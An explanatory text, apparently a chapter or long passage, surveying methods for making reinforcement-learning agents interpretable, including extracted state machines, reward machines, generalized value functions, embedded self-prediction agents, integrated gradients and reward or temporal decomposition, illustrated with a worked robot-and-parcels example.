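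Testing more strings helps but can never prove that two machines always agree. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) uses a proof instead. Its agents move over a grid, reading one cell and writing a symbol at each step. The agents learned by imitating recordings of an expert program whose internal states were hidden. One agent learned binary addition from 25 recordings, with numbers of at most three digits, and then added 5,000-digit numbers in tests without a wrong move.

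Papazov and colleagues extracted a discrete controller from each of several trained networks, in some cases by grouping memory vectors that lay close together. They then proved that the controllers correctly add or multiply inputs of any length. Another controller can simulate any Turing machine (a standard abstract model of a computer) that works on binary input. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all eight proofs. Each one matches the controller's states to stages of the expert program and shows that every permitted step preserves the match.

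They also built a bad controller for addition, with 14 states instead of the expert's 11. It reproduces every expert recording for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. The only evidence for the Atari machines is this kind of agreement with recorded play.

Carrying a proof over from the controller to the network requires a further assumption. For one type of network, the memory must always stay within a distance ε of the discrete state it stands for. If rounding changes each action score by at most ρ, and the right action leads every other by at least μ, the network and the controller act identically as long as

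μ > ε + 2ρ

With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, for example, a lead of more than 0.12 is enough. Papazov and colleagues support the assumption about ε with experiments but do not prove it for every input. Their method also relied on comparing the controller with a known correct algorithm, and nobody has one for playing Breakout.

### A machine for the task is not a machine for the policy

Reinforcement learning also uses state machines, called reward machines, to describe the task rather than the policy. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) defines a reward machine as a Moore machine whose outputs are rewards instead of actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must complete three subtasks in order and earns 1, 2 and 10 points for them. The machine tracks which subtask comes next, so that the agent is rewarded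 only for doing them in the right order.

For the robot in the corridor, a reward machine would record the colour of the last lamp and give a reward of 1 for the correct turn at the junction. The machine would be the same even if the robot always turned left.

People usually write reward machines by hand, but Dewidar and Umili's system learns them from images and rewards. One network turns each image into a symbol, and adjustable tables determine the next state and the reward. Training makes the predicted rewards match the real ones. A separate policy network picks the action based on the current image and the machine's state. In grid worlds where an agent had to visit some objects and sometimes avoid others, this system generally earned more reward than agents with an ordinary recurrent memory, especially when the task included something to avoid. The system needed the correct number of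 symbols, five, as an input.

Dewidar and Umili call their method far more explainable than a recurrent network. That is reasonable for the memory, since the policy gets its information about the past from the machine's state. But an ordinary network still chooses the action. A person could learn from the machine that the agent has visited the first object and still not know where it will go next, or why.

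An agent also may not have learned the machine behind its task. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with tasks whose machines were known. At each step either the agent or chance picked a symbol, with equal probability, and the agent earned a reward if the machine ended in an accepting state. The agent saw every symbol but had to infer the machine's state. Allchin then trained a simple classifier to predict that state from the network's internal features.

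Allchin looked closely at permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same one, so an agent that loses count can never recover. In 86 of 103 such tasks, the classifier could not identify the state well enough to pass, although the same kind of network could represent the state when trained to do so directly. Most of these agents also earned little reward. A few earned a lot without encoding the state, so even a high score combined with a correct reward machine does not show what a policy remembers.

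## How can an agent choose actions from predictions people can read?

A state machine can show what a policy does after each observation but not what the agent expects to gain, and a Q-value gives the expected gain only as a single number. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) designed an agent that predicts things people care about, such as how much damage a base will take or whether a spacecraft will land safely, and computes every Q-value from these predictions.

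### Predicting things other than reward

The predictions are generalized value functions (GVFs). An ordinary value function estimates how much reward will accumulate, and a GVF estimates how much of some other measurable quantity will. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) introduced GVFs as a way for a robot to store knowledge about the world. To define one, a person specifies a policy, a quantity to add up at each step, a rule for when to stop and a final amount to add at that point. For example, to predict how many more moves a game will last, they set the quantity to 1 per move and the final amount to 0.

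Sutton and colleagues tested the idea on the Critterbot, a mobile robot with many sensors. One GVF predicted how long the robot could drive forward before reaching an obstacle. Its policy was to drive forward, and it counted 1 for each time step until the front proximity sensor passed a threshold. A step lasted about 30 milliseconds, so a prediction of 40 meant about 1.2 seconds. The robot learned to predict this accurately, although it spent part of its training reversing or resting. Another GVF predicted how long a spinning wheel would take to stop. It became accurate again each time the researchers moved the robot, first from carpet into the air and then onto a wooden floor.

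A GVF's accuracy is clearly defined as how closely its prediction matches the amount that actually accumulates. But Sutton and colleagues only sketched how an agent might use many such predictions together to choose its actions.

Lin and colleagues use a simpler form, in which the policy is the agent's own and a constant discount γ replaces the stopping rule. For a list of features F, the prediction for taking action a in state s is the expected value of

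F(now) + γ · F(one step later) + γ² · F(two steps later) + …

Take the robot in room A again, and suppose that it earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers and loses 1 for each bump into a wall. The left door leads to one delivery. Going on from room B leads to three deliveries and one bump, which gives the reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, the predictions in room A are:

| Action | Parcels | Bumps |
|---|---|---|
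| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

The second row is correct only if the robot's policy is to go on from room B. If the robot would stop there, both numbers should be 0.

### From predictions to Q-values

An agent could learn such predictions on the side and still choose its actions in some other way. The predictions would then describe the consequences of an action but not the agent's reasons for taking it. Lin and colleagues prevent this with the embedded self-prediction (ESP) model, which computes each Q-value from the predictions alone:

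Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Here Q_F(s, a) is the list of predictions and C is the combining function, a neural network that turns the list into one number. The agent follows its greedy policy, always taking the action with the highest Q-value, and the GVFs predict what will happen under that policy.

For the robot, C can subtract bumps from parcels. The Q-values are then 1 − 0 = 1 for the left door and 2.7 − 0.9 = 1.8 for the right, as before. But a person can now see that the right door's advantage of 0.8 consists of +1.7 for parcels and −0.9 for bumps.

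Subtraction works because the reward is parcels minus bumps and both discounts are 0.9. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the general rule that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Q-value is the same weighted sum of the predictions of those features. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the parts of the reward.

A weighted sum of predictions is not always enough to choose the right action. In a strategy game that ends when a player loses a base, a player survives 50% damage to each of two bases but loses if one base takes 100% damage. A sum with equal weights can't distinguish the two cases, but a neural network can.

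The choice of features and discount also matters. With γ = 0, the predictions are just the features' current values, and the model becomes an ordinary network with hand-made inputs. If the only feature is the reward, its prediction is the Q-value, so the agent can play well without explaining anything.

### Training the two parts together

Lin and colleagues train the model with ESP-DQN, a variant of DQN whose replay buffer also stores the feature values at each step. For a step from s to s′, the target network (the older copy of the weights) picks the action a* that it rates highest in s′. This action sets the targets for both parts:

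Target for the combining function: r + β · Q′(s′, a*)

Target for the predictions: F + γ · Q′_F(s′, a*)

The primes on Q mark the target network's values. If the episode has ended, the targets are just r and F.

When the robot goes from room A to room B, it earns no reward, delivers nothing and bumps into nothing. If the target network already has the right values for room B, its highest-valued action there is going on, with a Q-value of 2 and predictions of 3 parcels and 1 bump. The combining function's target is therefore the usual 1.8, and the targets for the predictions are 2.7 parcels and 0.9 bumps.

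The error in the Q-value changes only the weights of the combining function. If it also changed the prediction network, training could turn "bumps" into any number that helped estimate reward, and the label would lose its meaning. GRAIL's learned version of "left of" carries this risk because reward shapes it directly.

The training is circular, though, because the predictions depend on the policy, the policy on the Q-values, and the Q-values on the predictions. Early in training, the target network might give stopping in room B a higher Q-value than going on. The targets for the right door would then be 0 parcels and 0 bumps. Once going on has the higher value, they become 2.7 and 0.9, and the combining function has to adjust to new inputs. The target network slows these changes. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues refreshed it only every 6,000 updates, and in the other two they blended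 in the new weights very gradually.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Lin and colleagues prove that ESP-Table, a simplified version of the method, finds the best policy under certain conditions. ESP-Table stores its predictions in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. A second table replaces the combining network. A function h, such as rounding, assigns each list of predictions to one of finitely many cells, and the second table holds one Q-value per cell.

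The main condition is Bellman sufficiency. Let Q_F⁺ be the predictions after one exact update, and B[Q] the Q-values after one exact update. The features and h are Bellman sufficient if, for every ESP model and any two state-action pairs (s, a) and (x, y),

h(Q_F⁺(s, a)) = h(Q_F⁺(x, y)) implies B[Q](s, a) = B[Q](x, y)

In words, two choices that fall in the same cell must be worth the same. A robot that predicted only bumps would violate this condition, because leaving by the left door and stopping in room B both involve no bumps, but the first is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.

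The condition is strict because it must hold for every set of values the tables could contain, including wrong ones. Parcels and bumps determine the robot's true Q-values exactly, but they still don't meet the condition. A half-trained table could predict one parcel for either door while greatly overestimating the value of room B, so the two doors would share a cell but have different values.

The theorem also assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning: the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. Then for any ε > 0 there is a number K of steps between refreshes of the target tables such that, with probability 1,

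π_t → π* and lim |Q_F,t(s, a) − Q_F*(s, a)| ≤ ε for all s and a

In other words, the policy becomes optimal, and every prediction ends up within ε of its true value under the optimal policy.

Two steps of the argument are less rigorous than this statement suggests. Lin and colleagues require that a small enough change in the predictions never moves them to another cell. Rounding violates this at the boundary between two cells, so this step holds only if the predictions stay away from the boundaries. They also use a single K throughout, chosen to be large enough for the estimates to settle between two refreshes, but in a random environment an unlucky run of experience can take longer to average out than any fixed K allows.

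They leave open whether a similar result holds for K = 1, which would match ordinary Q-learning. The theorem doesn't apply to neural networks. DQN has no general guarantee of convergence either, so the case for ESP-DQN depends on experiments.

### Dividing a preference into contributions

An ESP agent explains why it prefers one action, a, to another, b. For each feature, the explanation gives the difference Δ between the two predictions and a weight W. Lin and colleagues call it sound if these account for the whole preference:

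Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = W₁Δ₁ + W₂Δ₂ + … + WₙΔₙ

The robot's explanation is sound, since 1 × 1.7 + (−1) × 0.9 = 0.8. The weights 1 and −1 come directly from the combining function. A neural combining function has no fixed weight for each prediction, because the effect of one prediction can depend on the others.

Lin and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, the method behind the heat maps that Danesh and colleagues made for Atari agents. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to explain a network's output relative to a baseline input, which for images is often a black picture. In an ESP model, the predictions for the rejected action serve as the baseline. The method moves in a straight line from these to the predictions for the preferred action and averages the slope of C along the way:

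contribution of a feature = difference in its prediction × average slope of C for that feature

Suppose there are two predictions, x and y, and C(x, y) = xy. The rejected action has predictions (1, 1) and a Q-value of 1, and the preferred action has predictions (3, 2) and a Q-value of 6, so the difference to explain is 5. At a fraction α of the way along the line from (1, 1) to (3, 2), x = 1 + 2α and y = 1 + α.

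- The slope of C with respect to x is y, which rises from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5. Since x differs by 2, it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3.
- The slope with respect to y is x, which rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2. Since y differs by 1, it contributes 1 × 2 = 2.

The contributions add up to 5. They always match the difference, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, apart from a small numerical error. (Lin and colleagues approximate the average slope with 30 points.)

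However, how the credit is divided depends on the route. If x changes first, then y, x contributes 2 and y contributes 3. If y changes first, x contributes 4 and y contributes 1. All of these explanations are sound. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles, and they argued that no other route does so in general. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points to published counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and gives corrected conditions that single out the method.

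A contribution also doesn't show what would happen if a prediction changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a family of methods that includes integrated gradients. If the model can be moderately complex, a person who relies only on the contributions may do no better than chance at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output.

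Suppose the Q-value depends on a single prediction x through C(x) = 4x − x², with x = 0 for the rejected action and x = 3 for the preferred one. The Q-values are 0 and 3, so x contributes +3 to the difference. Raising x to 3.5 would lower the Q-value to 1.75, but a person who sees the +3 might conclude that more of x is better.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a model directly by changing an input and recomputing the output. This is easy in an ESP model because its combining function may have only 17 inputs, each with a name. To find out whether the agent would still defend a base if it predicted less damage there, a person can lower that prediction and see which action scores highest.

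### Shorter explanations

A chart with dozens of contributions is sound but hard to understand. Lin and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones. Khan, Poupart and Black introduced the idea for planning problems in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2009). Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues later used it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* for agents whose Q-values are plain sums.

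Suppose four features contribute +5, +3, +1 and −4, for a total preference of 5. The +5 alone outweighs the −4, so the minimal sufficient explanation contains only that feature. If the negative contribution were −6, the explanation would need both +5 and +3. Several sets of the same size may qualify, so Lin and colleagues choose the one with the largest contributions. They add the positive contributions from largest to smallest until their sum outweighs the negative total.

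The short version leaves out every reason against the action. In the example, a person who saw only the +5 would not know that the agent also expected a serious drawback. Lin and colleagues also show the complete chart and mark the bars that belong to the minimal explanation.

### Performance in three environments

Lin and colleagues tested ESP-DQN on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II. They mostly took the features from variables that the simulators provided. In Lunar Lander, these included the distance to the goal, velocity, tilt, engine use and whether the craft lands safely. For a continuous variable, the feature can be its change from one step to the next, so the GVF predicts how much the variable will change. The feature can also indicate whether the variable is in a certain region, such as a dangerous pole angle, so the GVF predicts how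 long the agent will spend there.

In Tug of War, two players each have a base at their end of each of two lanes. Every 30 seconds, each player chooses a lane and buys buildings that produce three types of unit. Marines beat Immortals, Immortals beat Banelings, and Banelings beat Marines. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If nobody has done so after 40 waves, the owner of the weakest base loses. The agent may have thousands of purchases to choose from and gets a reward only at the end, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

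One Tug of War agent used 17 features: the damage each type of unit would do to each of the four bases, which base would end up weakest, and whether the game would reach the 40-wave limit. Another used 131, including how many units of each type would survive in each part of the map.

Lin and colleagues compared the ESP agent with two DQNs. DQN-full had the same layers as the ESP agent, including the narrow middle layer of 17 or 131 numbers, but it learned only from reward, so these numbers had no assigned meaning. Vanilla DQN left out the prediction network and connected the combining network directly to the agent's input. They trained every agent ten times from different random seeds.

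On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, all the agents reached the same final performance, within statistical error, after about the same amount of experience. In Tug of War, the 17-feature ESP agent consistently won nearly 100% of its games, and its results varied less than those of the 131-feature version or the DQNs. DQN-full consistently failed to learn with 17 numbers in its middle layer. It learned with 131, but more slowly than the ESP agent.

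Lin and colleagues suspect that the 17-number bottleneck was too narrow for DQN-full. The ESP agent learned despite having the same bottleneck, presumably because each of the 17 numbers had its own training target. DQN-full had to learn what to pass through the layer from wins and losses alone.

The ESP agent therefore learned from more information, such as the damage to each base in every wave. Its success shows that the readable layer need not hurt performance, but not that readability helped. An agent that learned the same 17 predictions without using them to compute its Q-values would be a useful comparison. The win rate also covers only the opponent the agent trained against.

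### What the explanations revealed

In one Lunar Lander example, the craft was falling fast and rotating clockwise, and the agent chose the main engine. It preferred the main engine to the left engine mostly because of its predictions for velocity and safe landing, and the landing prediction alone was enough to explain the choice. This makes sense because the left engine would have sped up the rotation. The velocity prediction alone explained why the agent preferred the main engine to doing nothing. The right engine had almost the same Q-value as the main engine, and Lin and colleagues found the reasons for the agent's slight preference for the main engine more arbitrary.

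Agreement with common sense is fairly weak evidence, since people can often find a sensible explanation for a chart after seeing it. A Cart Pole test was more demanding because the right answer was known in advance. When the cart was near the right edge of the track and moving right, the agent pushed left, mainly because of the edge. Lin and colleagues then reversed the sign of every number in the state, which mirrored the situation at the left edge. A competent agent would push right, but this one still pushed left, towards the edge. The minimal sufficient explanation for this push was about the angle of the pole.

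They conclude that the agent gave too much weight to the pole and had not learned how dangerous the left edge was, probably because it had rarely been there. The contribution chart can't fully establish this, because a contribution is a weight times a difference in predictions. The edge might have contributed little because its weight was too small or because the agent failed to predict that it would leave the track. Comparing the prediction with a simulation from that state would show which.

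The Tug of War agent had a similar weakness. In a game against an unfamiliar opponent, a large enemy force was attacking its bottom lane. The agent had 1,500 minerals, enough for a defence, but it bought only one Baneling building there and lost the base. Lin and colleagues compared this choice with a larger purchase for the same lane. The agent predicted that the larger purchase would defend the lane better, but this counted for less than the damage it expected to do later with Banelings in the top lane. Its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack on the bottom lane. In another game it lost, the agent neglected its top base to attack in the bottom lane.

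These explanations are more useful than a Q-value alone because they suggest remedies, such as more practice near the left edge or more varied opponents. But Lin and colleagues chose the examples and interpreted them with expert knowledge of the game, so it is unclear how often the charts would lead other people to the right diagnosis.

### Sound explanations of false predictions

An explanation can be sound even if the agent's predictions are wrong, because soundness only concerns how the explanation relates to the agent's Q-values. Suppose someone leaves boxes in the corridor beyond room B, so the robot will bump into things three times instead of once. The true Q-value of the right door falls to 0.9 × (3 − 3) = 0, and the left door is now better. Until the robot learns about the boxes, it will still predict 0.9 bumps, go right and give the same explanation (+1.7 for parcels and −0.9 for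 bumps). That is still exactly why it goes right, even though it underestimates the bumps.

A prediction can also be wrong without affecting the choice. If the robot always predicted half the true number of bumps, the combining function could learn to subtract two points per bump instead of one. The robot would predict 0.45 bumps for the right door, and the Q-value would be 2.7 − 2 × 0.45 = 1.8, which is correct. The robot would still act well and its explanation would match its Q-values, but anyone who believed the bump prediction would expect too few collisions.

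Some false predictions are easy to spot. For example, the 131-feature agent sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving units. Lin and colleagues suggest an output layer that can't go below zero, which would prevent negative predictions but wouldn't make the others accurate.

Finding less obvious errors requires checking the predictions against what happens. Lin and colleagues did this at intervals during training by simulating the policy from a set of test states, once for each possible first action. The mean squared error was small by the end of training in all three environments. In Cart Pole, the error rose sharply before it fell, because an untrained agent drops the pole almost at once and so short a future is easy to predict.

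The test states came from running the agent's own policy, so situations the agent rarely meets have little effect on the average error. An agent can therefore have a low average error and still be wrong at the left edge of the track or under an unfamiliar attack, where a person would most want an explanation.

A low error doesn't guarantee that a GVF predicts anything. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, compared two GVFs for a signal that switches on and off. One rose shortly before the signal, as a prediction should. The other had the lower error, but it only repeated the signal's previous value and so rose too late to be useful. They found the same problem in a Minecraft world where an agent had to predict whether it could touch a wall. By a standard estimate of learning error, the better GVF predicted a touch only when the agent was already touching the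 wall. An explanation could be sound and still include a collision warning that comes too late to help.

### When will it happen?

Even an accurate GVF prediction doesn't show when an event will happen. With γ = 0.9, a prediction of 0.81 could mean that an event has an 81% chance of happening immediately or is certain to happen two steps later, since 0.9² = 0.81. Lin and colleagues used discounts of 0.99 and 0.9999 in their experiments, so a single prediction could cover hundreds of steps or more.

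Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, divide a GVF into one prediction per time step. If O_h is the expected amount of a feature h steps from now, then

GVF = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …

The method learns predictions that cover one step, two steps and so on, and subtracts each from the next to get the term for each step. It was tested on a Taxi problem in which the taxi uses fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was likely to pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it was likely to refuel first, between steps 4 and 12, and pick up the passenger from step 18 onwards. These predictions show the fuel level at which the policy changes its plan, which would be hard to see in a discounted total.

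Unlike an ESP model, this method explains a policy that has already been trained, so the agent doesn't use the predictions to choose its actions. Over ten runs, the mean squared error for each type of event was below 0.001. But the largest errors in predicted probability averaged between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose, depending on the event, and between 0.21 and 0.78 for actions it rejected. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable, which is fair for a typical state. However, a comparison between two actions always involves a rejected one, and an error of 0.78 could make a likely event look improbable.

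### Who chooses the features?

ESP requires people to supply the features, although a main attraction of deep learning is that networks find their own. Lin and colleagues argue that the benefit of a good explanation often outweighs this drawback, because without named features an explanation has to rely on something like a saliency map. They add that many applications already have meaningful features, or experts who could define them with reasonable effort.

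The reply is convincing for their experiments, where the simulators provided most of the variables. But the agents also observed short lists of numbers, such as the cart's position and speed. If an agent received only images, someone would have to write detectors for its features, at least for training, much as SDRL needed them for ladders and keys.

The choice of features also limits what an explanation can contain. If an agent has no feature for the left edge of the track, its chart can't have a bar for that edge, and the edge's influence will appear under another feature or not at all. Adding features reduces this risk but makes the explanation harder to read. Lin and colleagues had to split the charts for their 131-feature agent into 11 groups, and they say such agents will need an interface that lets people explore the predictions step by step.

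An agent can choose for itself what to predict. In *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making* (2021), Kearney, Günther and colleagues let an agent adjust its own GVFs according to how much they helped it to act. In a task where the observations did not fully reveal the state, it performed about as well as with GVFs that experts had chosen. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) describes an agent in which one network separates an image into objects and proposes a quantity to predict for each, and a second network learns the predictions.

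This removes the human labour from training but brings back the problem of unnamed symbols. The agent invents quantities that help it earn reward, and these may not match anything people have a word for, so someone would have to work out what each one measures, as Sartor and colleagues did for symbol_5.

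## What else can an agent predict to explain itself?

ESP agents compute their Q-values from predictions of features that people chose. Researchers have also built agents that predict separate kinds of reward, future states, properties of objects or answers to questions about the environment. These predictions directly explain a choice only if the agent used them to make it.

### One Q-value for each kind of reward

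Reward functions often add up several quantities. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the strategy game Dota 2 whose reward combined more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. An ordinary DQN learns only from the total. With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward for each action, adds up each action's Q-values and takes the action with the highest sum.

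The robot in room A earns 1 for each parcel and loses 1 for each bump, so it has these Q-values:

| Action | Parcels | Bumps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 | 1.8 |

This is an ESP model whose combining function is addition, C(x, y) = x + y. The ESP robot predicted the number of bumps and gave it a weight of −1. Here the bump reward already includes the minus sign, so both weights are 1 and the contributions are again +1.7 and −0.9. Because the slopes of C are constant, integrated gradients would give the same contributions along any path.

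However, the explanation can only cover things that earn or lose reward. In Tug of War, where the only reward is 1 for a win, the explanation would show roughly the chance of winning and nothing about damage to the bases.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also include the most important drawbacks in their minimal sufficient explanations. If the contributions are +5, +3, +1, −5.5 and −0.5, the positive part is +5 and +3. The negative part is the smallest set of drawbacks that makes both reasons necessary. Here that is just −5.5, because +5 alone would not outweigh it.

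### Parts that describe different futures

Researchers first split rewards to speed up learning. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Their agent, HRA, learned close to 1,800 GVFs, each about reaching one place in a maze. To value an object, it multiplied the GVF for the object's location by a weight, such as 10 for a pellet or −1,000 for a ghost. It then added up the values of all the objects to choose a move. (The best version also rescaled the positive values and added bonuses for exploration.)

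| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier results | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

The last row shows that having the objects' locations was not enough to do well. But people had also helped HRA by specifying which information mattered for each prediction.

Van Seijen and colleagues then added a memory of action sequences that the agent had used to complete a level without losing a life. When the agent played that level again, the memory gave each recorded action such a high value that the agent always took it. The agent reached the maximum score of 999,990, but the GVFs no longer explained its moves on memorized levels.

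Even when the predictions do choose the action, they can be misleading, because each one depends on an assumption about what the agent will do next. There are three ways to train the Q-values for the robot's right door:

| Assumed choice in room B | Parcels | Bumps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each reward type separately | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Random | 1.35 | −0.45 | 0.9 |
| Best for the total | 2.7 | −0.9 | 1.8 |

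In the first row, the parcel value is for a robot that goes on from room B, while the bump value is for one that stops there. No single policy could achieve both. The robot would still go right, but it would wrongly predict three parcels and no bumps in its explanation. If the left door were worth 2, the robot would also choose the wrong door. In the second row, the values are consistent with each other, but they are for a robot that acts at random, and they make the left door look better.

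Van Seijen and colleagues tried both methods. In a test where an agent collected five fruits on a 10 × 10 grid, HRA did best when it assumed random moves, and it clearly beat a DQN with the same network. The GVFs for Ms. Pac-Man also assumed random moves. They were good enough for choosing actions, but they did not predict the results of the agent's own policy.

Juozapaitis and colleagues use the third method. Each Q-value's target assumes the agent next takes the action with the highest total, as in ESP-DQN. They prove that every part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy, given the usual conditions for Q-learning, but the proof covers only Q-values stored in tables, not neural networks.

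They compared the methods in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster, where they could calculate the correct values. On average over five runs, their version of DQN learned the best policy and almost exactly the right parts, whereas HRA failed at both. In the cell directly below the treasure, HRA kept walking into a wall instead of moving up. It calculated the wall move's gold value as if it could still fetch the gold later, and the treasure value as if it could still take the treasure. Moving up would end the episode and give only the treasure, so HRA gave that move a lower total value.

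In Lunar Lander, they split the reward into eight parts and found that bonuses meant to guide learning dominated the decisions of agents that landed well. Near the landing pad, for instance, speed and distance to the pad mattered much more than the penalty for crashing. They also found a fault that the total Q-value alone might never have revealed. HRA had large positive Q-values for some penalties, which is impossible if the values are right. They traced this to the training algorithm, which produced small positive errors early on that later updates amplified.

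*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy network using value estimates. The separate values influence training, but the policy network picks the action, so the sum of those values doesn't fully explain a choice.

People usually split the reward by hand. *TalkToAgent* (2025) instead gives the reward function's code to a language model, which returns the separate parts with short names. A program can easily check that the parts add up to the original reward, but a person still has to check the names.

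### When each reward will arrive

Q-values can also be split by time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount of 0.95, the expected rewards at each step are:

Up: 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 3.26 = 3.26

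Down: 0 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52

The undiscounted rewards are equal, so the drone goes down only because it gets the coins sooner that way. Unlike the method of Ruggeri and colleagues, which explains a finished policy, this method computes the Q-value from the separate predictions. The sum includes a final term for all rewards beyond the chosen horizon, so it leaves none out.

Towers and colleagues converted existing Atari DQNs to this design. The new agents scored 399 in Breakout (up from 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (up from 1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (up from 2,433). The conversion included further training, so the higher scores don't show that splitting the Q-value helps. Training was about 10% slower than for an ordinary DQN.

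The Space Invaders agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. In a Seaquest example, firing brought a reward slightly sooner than waiting but made no difference after that. A person could infer that the agent would probably fire a moment later anyway.

Each predicted reward needed its own training target. When Towers and colleagues trained only the sum, the individual predictions did not converge to the right values, because many lists of rewards have the same total.

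### Which future does a Q-value stand for?

The same ambiguity makes it hard to infer from a Q-value which future the agent expects. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove this in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* with an example, adapted here to a robot. The robot stands at a fork where an upper and a lower corridor each lead to a room with two exits. In both rooms, one exit gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1, with no discounting. The robot can get 2 by either route, so both corridors have a Q-value of 2. Someone who knows only this value can't tell which room the robot expects to visit.

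Yau and colleagues conclude that no post hoc method can provide such explanations, but the example only rules out methods that use the Q-value alone. Someone with a map of the building and the Q-values for every room could predict where the robot will go by following the highest values along each corridor. But Yau and colleagues want to know which futures the robot's estimates came from during training, and these can differ from the predicted route if the training experience was unrepresentative.

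They therefore have the agent learn a belief map alongside its Q-values. For each state and action, the map H(s, a) lists how often the agent expects to take every possible action in every possible state from then on, with later visits discounted. After each step from s to s′, the agent updates both:

Q(s, a) moves towards r + β · Q(s′, a*)

H(s, a) moves towards 1 for the current state and action + β · H(s′, a*)

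Here a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. Each number in the map is a GVF that counts visits.

Multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding up the results should give the Q-value. For the robot's right door, the map contains 1 expected visit to "go right in room A", which has a reward of 0, and 0.9 expected visits to "go on in room B", which has a reward of 2. The total is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

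Yau and colleagues prove that this match is exact throughout training if the Q-values and the map are stored in tables that start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the robot goes on from room B for the first time. The Q-value of that action rises from 0 to 0.2 and its expected number of visits rises from 0 to 0.1, which match because 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the robot next goes right from room A, the Q-value of going right rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. The map for that action now shows 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 expected visits to "go on in room B", and 0.009 × 2 = 0.018.

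Both estimates are still far too low, but the map shows exactly what the Q-value consists of. The proof extends this to every update by showing that if the map and the Q-value match before an update, they also match afterwards, because the update changes both in the same proportions.

The guarantee doesn't hold for a DQN. Its weights start at random values, so the Q-values and the map don't match at the beginning. Starting both networks at zero output wouldn't restore the guarantee, because updating a network changes its estimates for other states too, while updating a table changes only one entry, and the two networks can change in different ways.

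This matters because the agent chooses its actions from the Q-values without using the map. With tables, the exact match still links the map to the chosen action, but with a DQN the map may describe a future that has little to do with the Q-value.

The tests compared the maps with simulations of the agent's behaviour in Blackjack, Cart Pole and Taxi. One Blackjack agent, which had learned from a small, fixed set of experiences, stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated the risk of exceeding 21, an error that a simulation of real games would not reveal. In Taxi, the maps for two actions showed different but equally good routes, so the ambiguity does occur in practice.

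Yau and colleagues confirmed the match numerically for tables but judged the DQN maps mainly by eye. The maps are also large. Even after they divided Cart Pole's states into 162 groups, the network needed 648 outputs to cover two actions. They suggest predicting human concepts instead of individual states, such as whether a chess piece will be pinned. That would make the method more like ESP, but the agent still wouldn't use the predictions to choose its action.

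### Predictions that an agent finds in the image

Both reward types and concepts require people to decide what the agent should predict. OC-GVF, the agent in *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*, makes this decision itself. It finds objects with slot attention, which learns to reconstruct each image from five parts, or slots, that tend to capture separate objects. The agent learns one GVF for each slot, and its Q-network receives the five predictions together with ordinary features of the image.

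The predictions therefore influence the choice of action, but so do the other image features. A person who understood all five GVFs still couldn't tell how much they contributed to a choice. The agent also makes each prediction for a state as a whole instead of for each action, to keep training stable, so the GVFs can't directly show how two actions differ.

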